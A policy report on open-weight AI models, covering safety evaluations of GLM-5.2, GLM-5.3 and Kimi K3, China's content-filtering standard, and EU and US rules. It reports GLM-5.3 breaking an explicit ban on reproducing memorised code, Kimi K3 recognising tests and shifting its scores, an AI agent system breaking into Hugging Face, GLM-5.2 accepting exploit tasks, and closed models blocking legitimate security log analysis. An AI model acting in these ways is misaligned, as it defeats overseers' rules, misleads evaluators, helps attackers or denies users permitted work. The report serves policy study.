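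Few people who download a model have Z.ai's resources or its knowledge of the GLM series, but this case shows how much ability a developer can add to weights that are already public. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have been useful only if it had come close to what Z.ai achieved by August. Developers therefore need to report how much effort and expertise they put into such a test, and to repeat it when better training methods appear.

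### What developers publish

OpenAI published the worst-case study of gpt-oss and details of how it filtered the model's biology data. Most developers of open models disclose much less.

According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2's safeguards, cyber ability or resistance to hijacking. The Next Web adds that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, which is a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

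Z.ai did more for GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the trained refusals come with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

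GLM-5.3's documentation page lists scores on three cyber benchmarks, which measure how well the model finds and exploits software flaws, but not how often it refuses to do so. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai also hadn't disclosed the training data specific to this model.

These gaps exist despite local expertise. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a long technical assessment of severe AI risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), including self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), examines five areas: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. It does not list biological weapons among them. A research institute's report also can't replace a developer's own results for the model it is about to release.

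### What the tests leave out

People often run a modified version of a model instead of the original. The documentation page for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, and there may be others. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that it believed Z.ai used for its customers. It checked on two standard benchmarks that this version performed as Z.ai had reported, but these benchmarks don't measure whether compression affects refusals. A company that uses another version needs to repeat the refusal tests on the exact file it will run.

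CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also doesn't break down its refusal results by language. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, 2026) found that safety results vary with language, input type and testing method, so CAISI's results may not hold for users who write in Chinese or Arabic. Results on political questions often differ between languages too.

Access to tools can also change how a model behaves. CAISI's 30 malicious requests were single messages, so they don't show whether the model would still refuse midway through a long task with access to files and the web. Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. When Irregular explicitly banned GLM-5.3 from reproducing memorised code, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. A refusal test wouldn't reveal this, because the model accepted the task and then broke its rules. Irregular advises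 companies to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 and found that it almost always recognised when it was being tested. The model's scores for misaligned behaviour and persuasion also changed several-fold between two test configurations. Anzen Research warns that some of the audit's refusal figures reflect the hosting provider's filter as well as the model.

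Refusal rates also don't measure how much harm a model causes in use, including how many attacks it makes possible, or how many security flaws defenders fix with its help. Axios cites research that found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

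Government results often arrive after people have downloaded the weights. The Kimi K3 assessment came out just before the weights did, but CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after that model's release. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. None of the evaluations above covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3's results are a poor guide even to K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot trained that model further and says it removed hacking data.

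## How does China regulate filtering and values in generative models?

China's rules for generative models specify how long a keyword list should be, what share of test questions a model should refuse, and which political values its answers must respect. Few governments go into this much technical detail. Chinese companies also make most of the leading open-weight models, so training to meet these rules affects people abroad who download the models.

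### Binding rules and a voluntary standard

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办) and six other government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Most of the wording is general. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that a set of 2023 rules on synthetic media binds both the companies that supply the technology and those that run the service.

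The CAC enforces the Interim Measures mainly through a filing system. If a public service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file the service before launch. An application that directly uses a model someone else has filed needs only a simpler registration with a local CAC office. Either way, the application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

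At the end of 2025, China had 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to the newsletter China Policy. By 31 October 2026, the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

The technical detail is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the standard. According to its introduction, generative AI is useful but has created many new risks, so China urgently needs a safety baseline.

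The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended and has no legal force of its own. Most of its numerical criteria are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Companies still have good reason to treat them as minimums. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, describes how companies submit their annotation rules, keyword list and test questions when they apply to launch a service. Officials then run their own tests. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does.

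### Checking the training data

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- two risks for sensitive uses such as medicine and finance, where an answer may be badly wrong or useless.

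A developer first samples each proposed data source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sample contains any of the first 29 risks, the developer should not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit.

The developer then filters all the data using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks, and tests what remains. People check at least 4,000 items for each type of media, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. A source with 5% bad content would pass the source check, but its data would fail both later tests unless it was filtered first.

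These limits can reduce a model's exposure to unwanted material, but they aren't strict enough to prevent it from learning about a subject. The data would still pass if 160 items in a sample of 4,000 contained prohibited content. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology content far more thoroughly.

The assessment also covers paperwork, and every sampled record must comply. Assessors check the licences of at least 10% of open datasets, 10% of commercial data contracts and 1,000 items that the developer collected itself. They check another 100 self-collected items for data whose owners had forbidden collection. They look for permission in 10% of the text that users typed in, or in 1,000 items of it. They also examine 4,000 random items for personal information and another 4,000 for sensitive personal information, and check that the people concerned consented or that another legal ground applies.

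Developers must have separate annotation rules for examples that teach the model a skill and examples that make it safer. A second person must approve every safety example, while batches of skill examples need only spot checks.

### Keywords and test questions

The table gives the standard's main numerical requirements for keywords and test questions. "Political" here covers all eight risks under core socialist values, including violence and pornography.

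| Item | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updates | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 | 200 for each political risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly | None |
| General test questions | 2,000 | 50 for each political or discrimination risk, 20 for each other risk | Monthly | At least 90% acceptable answers in a human check and a software check, each using at least 1,000 questions |
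| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each political or discrimination risk | Monthly | At least 95% refused, out of at least 300 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each topic | Monthly | At most 5% refused, out of at least 300 |

The questions a model must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and national heroes, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A specialised model can leave out topics outside its field, but must then refuse questions about them.

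Suppose a developer tests a text model on the minimum number of questions. Human reviewers accept 915 of 1,000 answers (91.5%), the software accepts 940 (94%), and the model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), so it passes all three checks. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), which is over the limit of 15 (5%). Since every result has to meet its target, the model fails the assessment of its output.

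The developer might retrain the model to be less cautious. If the model then wrongly refuses 12 questions and correctly refuses only 282 of the other 300 (94%), it fails again, this time by three questions. Together, the two limits stop a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. They also give developers a reason to train models to give acceptable answers about Chinese politics and history. This fits the official wording that researchers have found in DeepSeek's answers.

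Because the samples are small, a model can pass by luck. One that refuses 93% of the relevant questions over the long run would still pass a 300-question test about one time in ten. The developer also writes the questions, so an easy set could let a weak model score well.

The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any other processing. A developer therefore has to change the model itself to reach the 90% mark, because filtering a badly trained model's output doesn't count. Those changes remain in any weights the developer publishes, which may help explain why some political restrictions persist when people run Chinese models on their own hardware.

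### Controls while the service is running

After launch, the provider should scan users' prompts with keywords, classifiers or other methods, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited content. It needs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and must repeat its safety assessment after important updates. Users must also have an easy way to stop the provider from training on what they type. The standard suggests making this option reachable within four clicks.

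Separate rules apply to models that run on a user's device. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the device must have a security module that checks the model's output against a keyword list and keeps logs. When the device is online, the provider must update the keywords and send security fixes.

This shows that a regulator can require filters for a model running outside the developer's servers, at least when a company controls the surrounding software. Three of the 133 services filed in September and October 2026 were for phones. Someone who downloads the weights separately can still run them without the security module.

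### Weights, foreign users and downstream developers

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The standard likewise defines a generative AI service as one that provides generated content to the public through a chat window or an API.

Uploading model weights does not fit that definition well, because the developer isn't generating content for anyone. If the same developer also runs a chatbot in China, as many do, it must file the chatbot. A user in Canada who runs the downloaded model and a Chinese company that uses it only for internal work are both outside the filing system.

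A downstream developer in China comes under the rules when it opens a product to the public. If the product directly uses a filed model, local registration is enough. The CAC's notice doesn't specify how much a company can fine-tune its own copy before it must file separately. An earlier technical document, from February 2024, required providers building on someone else's model to use a filed one. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Llama, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get approval after enough fine-tuning. The clause doesn't appear in the later draft or the final standard.

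China Policy reports that the CAC's recurring internet clean-up campaigns now extend to open-source communities. Platforms that host models can face penalties if they fail to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic models and datasets. A draft standard for these platforms is also under review. These measures can limit what spreads on Chinese sites such as ModelScope, which has about 170,000 models, but Hugging Face, a US site, has more than two million.

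### Open-source policy and the 2026 export rules

The Chinese government has strong reasons to let companies keep publishing weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on the website of a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen and argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models. Open releases also bring attention to companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves.

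The Interim Measures commit the state to "equal emphasis" on development and security, and Xi Jinping repeated the idea in a July 2026 speech. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Xi called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI controllable and improving measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance development and security.

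In July 2026, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described reports that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on both closed and open models, with stricter controls for more advanced ones.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list. Companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

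The ministry says the aim is to prevent misuse, protect sensitive systems and keep AI under human control. It also says it wants to support open source. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as the company applies.

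Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without an export licence. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November, but a temporary registration requirement began on the day of the announcement. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad, and must name the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. This works for an ordinary licensing deal, but a public release has no single recipient or destination, so the ministry will learn little about who obtains the model.

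Registration doesn't seem to have stopped open releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a 22 October report from a state-media-affiliated source that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply for now but is making clear that it could.

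How much the rules would limit dangerous abilities depends on how officials apply the new categories to general-purpose models. GLM-5.3, for example, can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The commerce ministry told reporters that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds and that most AI technology would remain free to export, according to 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

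### Enforcement and its priorities

There is a good case that the Chinese system proves governments can enforce detailed technical duties. Officials test models themselves and can refuse to let a service launch, and more than a thousand services have completed the process. In independent tests, Chinese models follow Chinese content rules more closely than Western models do. Companies have evidently found ways to turn a broad duty about values into training data, filters and test scores.

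The number of filings doesn't show how well each service complies. Bit Wise reports that developers run the standard's tests themselves and that almost none hire an outside tester, although the rules allow it. Several Chinese lawyers said that the requirements on data sources and copyright are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing said that companies can hide non-compliant training data. CSET also doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while companies compete so fiercely and update models so quickly. Enforcement is therefore probably stronger for requirements that officials can check by questioning the model than for those that depend on records the developer controls.

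China's system also depends on powers that many governments lack or wouldn't want. China keeps out foreign services such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people who post on its main platforms have to verify their identity. Another country could copy the tests more easily than these conditions, which help make the tests effective.

A more critical reading is that the system is mainly a tool of political control. The requirements for keywords and refusals cover only the political and discrimination groups, and the required number of general test questions per risk is higher for those groups than for the others. Under the February 2024 document, developers were to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The May 2024 draft omitted that passage, and the final standard's list of 31 risks does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons.

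The list includes terrorism, physical harm and any other content banned by law, so a developer could reasonably include questions about weapons. But the standard sets no pass mark for exploit tasks, so a model could meet every numerical target and still help with technical attacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks.

Beijing also has less reason to restrict model weights for political control than for cybersecurity. Webster argues that a dissident with an open model would still have to reach people through closely monitored platforms, and that running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. Anyone in the world with a copy could use it in a cyberattack on Chinese interests, and Webster thinks this risk could eventually persuade the government to restrict open releases.

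The CAC could add cyber and biological misuse to its required tests without changing the filing system. But given GLM-5.2's results, short questions would be a poor measure of cyber misuse, so the CAC would need longer, more realistic tasks. For open-weight models, it would also need to test versions with their refusals removed.

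## What do laws in Europe and the United States require of developers who release weights?

The EU's AI Act applies to most companies that offer a general-purpose model in Europe, including those that give the weights away, and adds safety duties for the most powerful models. The United States has no comparable federal statute. Three states regulate the largest developers, while the federal government relies on voluntary testing and export controls. Unlike the Chinese standard, none of these rules sets a minimum keyword-list size or refusal rate.

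### Which models the EU rules cover

The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover models that can perform a wide range of tasks competently and that developers can build into many products. Because that definition is vague, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

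For an ordinary text model, the Commission estimates the computing used in training as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the weights.

Whether a model counts depends on how much computation its training took, not on its size alone. One model in the guidelines has only 600 million parameters but is over the limit, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which keeps it below the limit at 7.5 × 10^22. An image generator with 1 billion parameters, which took 200,000 processor-hours to train, is almost exactly at the limit.

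A model's developer, wherever it is based, is normally the "provider", the company responsible for the model under the EU AI Act. A developer acting commercially places a model on the EU market when it uploads the weights to a public hub and people in the EU can download them, even for free. The hub does not become the provider. A developer outside the EU can avoid this role by clearly excluding use and distribution in the EU. If it does, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead.

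### The basic duties and the open-source exemption

Article 53 of the Act gives providers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

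A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties and doesn't need to appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train the model.

The exemption covers fewer models than people usually call "open source". The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. Research-only licences don't qualify, nor do licences that make very large companies ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer can sell optional support but can't charge for the model itself.

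Developers can take some safety measures without losing the exemption. A licence can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory. Developers can also verify the identity of people who download the weights.

None of the four duties requires developers to filter outputs or train a model to refuse requests, so they can release a small open model with no safeguards and still comply with this part of the Act.

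### Working out the systemic-risk threshold

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, the model on which the company built K2.5, shows how the calculation works. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

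6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is about 30% of the threshold. Moonshot could have trained a model of this size on about 52 trillion tokens before crossing it. A model with 100 billion active parameters would cross it at about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so it defines P as the total number of parameters. Using the total for Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, would give almost 10^26 operations, nearly ten times the threshold. The guidelines also give a more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, those operations depend on the active parameters.

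The developer also has to count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of any private synthetic data, including data it later discards. It doesn't have to count the training of a teacher model used for distillation, so a distilled model can gain abilities from a much larger model while staying below the threshold.

When a developer trains its own model further, the later training counts as part of the same model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, for example, so Z.ai can't treat it as a new model.

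### Other routes to systemic risk

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if training it took fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools.

The annex also presumes a large effect on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. This criterion works better for models offered through an API than for downloadable ones, because companies that run the weights themselves may never register with the developer.

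Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The notice can be due before training is complete, since developers plan large training runs in advance. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its filters or refusal training, because the Commission treats these as ways of reducing a risk that still exists. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

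### Safety duties for systemic-risk models

Providers of open models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption. Article 55 also requires them to:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

For an open model, the last duty matters mainly before release, when thieves could take the weights. Incident reporting is harder after release, because the developer may never hear about a problem on someone else's computer.

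The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It is voluntary, but providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission may ask them for more information.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, filtering prompts and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and initially withholding the weights. A developer can choose among these, but its safeguards must be robust enough for the way it releases the model. The Code mentions fine-tuning attacks as one example of what the safeguards may have to withstand.

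Refusal training alone would probably not be enough for an open-weight model, since Hossain and colleagues overcame it in every model they tested. The developer would need another safeguard, such as training-data filtering, or good evidence that the model adds little danger even without refusals.

### When a downstream developer becomes a provider

Most companies that fine-tune a model don't take on the provider's duties, because most fine-tuning falls well below the European Commission's limit, according to its *General FAQ*. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For Kimi K2, that is about 10^24 operations, or another 5.2 trillion tokens of training.

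Cursor's Composer 2 may be an exception. If only a quarter of its computing came from the Kimi base, as the Cursor executive said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's, or nine times the limit. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, Cursor would probably be the provider of the modified model. Cursor's documentation, copyright policy and data summary would need to cover only its own changes.

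Cursor's training might also have pushed the model over the systemic-risk threshold. If the Kimi base took 3 × 10^24 operations and this was a quarter of the total, the finished model took 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission counts the computation used to train the weights a developer reuses, so a company can reach the threshold by building on a model that was below it.

If the downstream company doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the limit for an original without systemic risk is instead a third of 10^23 operations. For a model like Kimi K2, this would be about 174 billion tokens, one-thirtieth of the usual amount. A developer that keeps its computing figures secret could therefore create legal duties for its customers.

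The one-third limit is a poor guide to safety, because removing safeguards takes very little computing. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the amount used to train them. Someone could fine-tune on 600 times as much data and stay within the limit.

The Commission presents that limit as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model does so, even if it takes little computing. But a person who uploads an altered copy as a hobby may not be acting commercially, and these duties would then not apply.

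### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards and order a recall. For an open model, a recall could stop the developer from distributing the weights and make hosting platforms more willing to take them down, but it wouldn't affect copies that others have already downloaded.

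Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain these models if that is impossible or would be disproportionately difficult, but they must explain the gaps in their copyright policy and data summary.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its best-known change delayed most rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and medical devices. The Omnibus kept the main duties for general-purpose models but removed the Commission's power to give the Code of Practice general legal force, so the Code remains voluntary.

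According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, amendments to the AI Act gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over products built on general-purpose models. Developers of generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

The Omnibus also enacted the ban on "nudifier" systems, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. The ban is the clearest EU rule on filtering, because its explanatory text lists training-data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as possible safeguards. It covers outcomes that can be produced without "significant technical modification" of the system. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether a short round of fine-tuning is significant enough to free the original developer from responsibility.

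### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence the government can check.

As passed in 2025, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Training Kimi K2 took about 3% of SB 53's threshold. Even a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach it.

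A developer whose model is over the limit must publish a basic report on it at release. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

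SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so releasing weights counts as deployment. The law's required framework must explain how the developer protects weights from theft, but only for unreleased weights. A company can publish its weights if it follows its framework and makes the required disclosures, even if the model's safeguards are easy to remove.

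New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). The audits begin in 2028 and could show whether a company follows the safety practices it publishes.

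These three laws do not cover most early-stage developers. That spares small teams a lot of paperwork, but a start-up can release a model without any safeguards and have no obligations under them. California may soon require more of developers. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of four further AI bills that OpenAI supported. The four bills concerned independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots.

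### Voluntary testing and export controls

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026).

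The government's other actions made the system look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Lawfare's analysis, the result works like a licensing system.

It is unclear how the Trump administration's AI testing framework treats open weights. In early November, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that the government would not disclose details. An open-weight developer therefore can't check whether the framework covers its model or what tests the government would run.

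The action against Anthropic worked because its models are closed. To stop an open model from spreading, the government would have to act before the developer published the weights, partly because American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that is already public.

### Pending federal proposals

Congress is considering several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The act would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that it would override state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, but not child-safety laws. The act was still a proposal in October.

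Senate negotiators have discussed a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state laws. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

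Anthropic has circulated its own discussion draft, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. The draft would require outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators' findings.

Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, partly because it would prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. He also sees some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, such as stronger provisions on company security. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

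### Three example releases

Fewer rules cover a model's values than its dangers. The EU could treat large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't prescribe political answers. In the United States, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It affects companies that sell to those agencies, but not developers that only publish weights.

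The table applies the rules to three hypothetical models, all released in the EU and the United States under a free and open-source licence. It leaves out the EU's image rules and the pending American bills.

| Release | EU duties | US state duties | US federal position | Filtering or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's chat model: 3 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens, about 1.4 × 10^23 operations | Copyright policy and training-data summary | None under the three laws | Too small for a framework aimed at top models | No requirement |
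| Large Chinese model: 100 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens, about 1.8 × 10^25 operations | All four basic duties, an EU representative, notification, and the systemic-risk duties | None under SB 53, because it is below 10^26 operations | No published duty | The EU requires the developer to reduce systemic risks, which may involve filters or refusals, but sets no political values |
| Large American company's model: 300 billion active parameters, 60 trillion tokens, about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | Same as for the Chinese model | Safety framework and incident reports in California now and in New York from 2027; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Voluntary testing before release | Same EU duty; the states require disclosure of safety practices but no particular filter; neutrality rules apply only to sales to federal agencies |

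## What could regulators require that would still work after release?

Once people have copied a model's weights, no regulator can make the developer repair or withdraw every copy. Regulators can still set requirements for the developer before release, and for companies that distribute the model or run it for customers afterwards. In the summer of 2026, American technology companies argued publicly over how strict such requirements should be.

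### The dispute over open weights

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the argument to Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in July. US officials reportedly considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies were already warning policymakers about powerful open models, and adds that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

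On 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which more than 250 other organisations signed. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign. The signatories have commercial interests too. For example, Nvidia sells processors that run open models, and Fireworks AI hosts such models.

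Microsoft and the other signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue on safety grounds that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure that outsiders can't inspect, whereas many researchers can look for weaknesses in an open model. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

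Another argument for openness is that safety depends on how people deploy a model. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the website software Drupal, gives the example of a model that writes a database command. The command can't run unless someone has connected the model to a database and given it permission. This argument is strong for AI agents but weaker when the information itself is dangerous, because a person can act on instructions for a weapon without giving the model any permissions.

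Defenders also have a practical reason to want open models. In July an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that closed models blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left its systems.

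This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate security work, but it doesn't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it rarely refuses technical attack work, which also helps attackers. The break-in isn't evidence of harm from open weights either, because the intruder was a set of models that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face itself says the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

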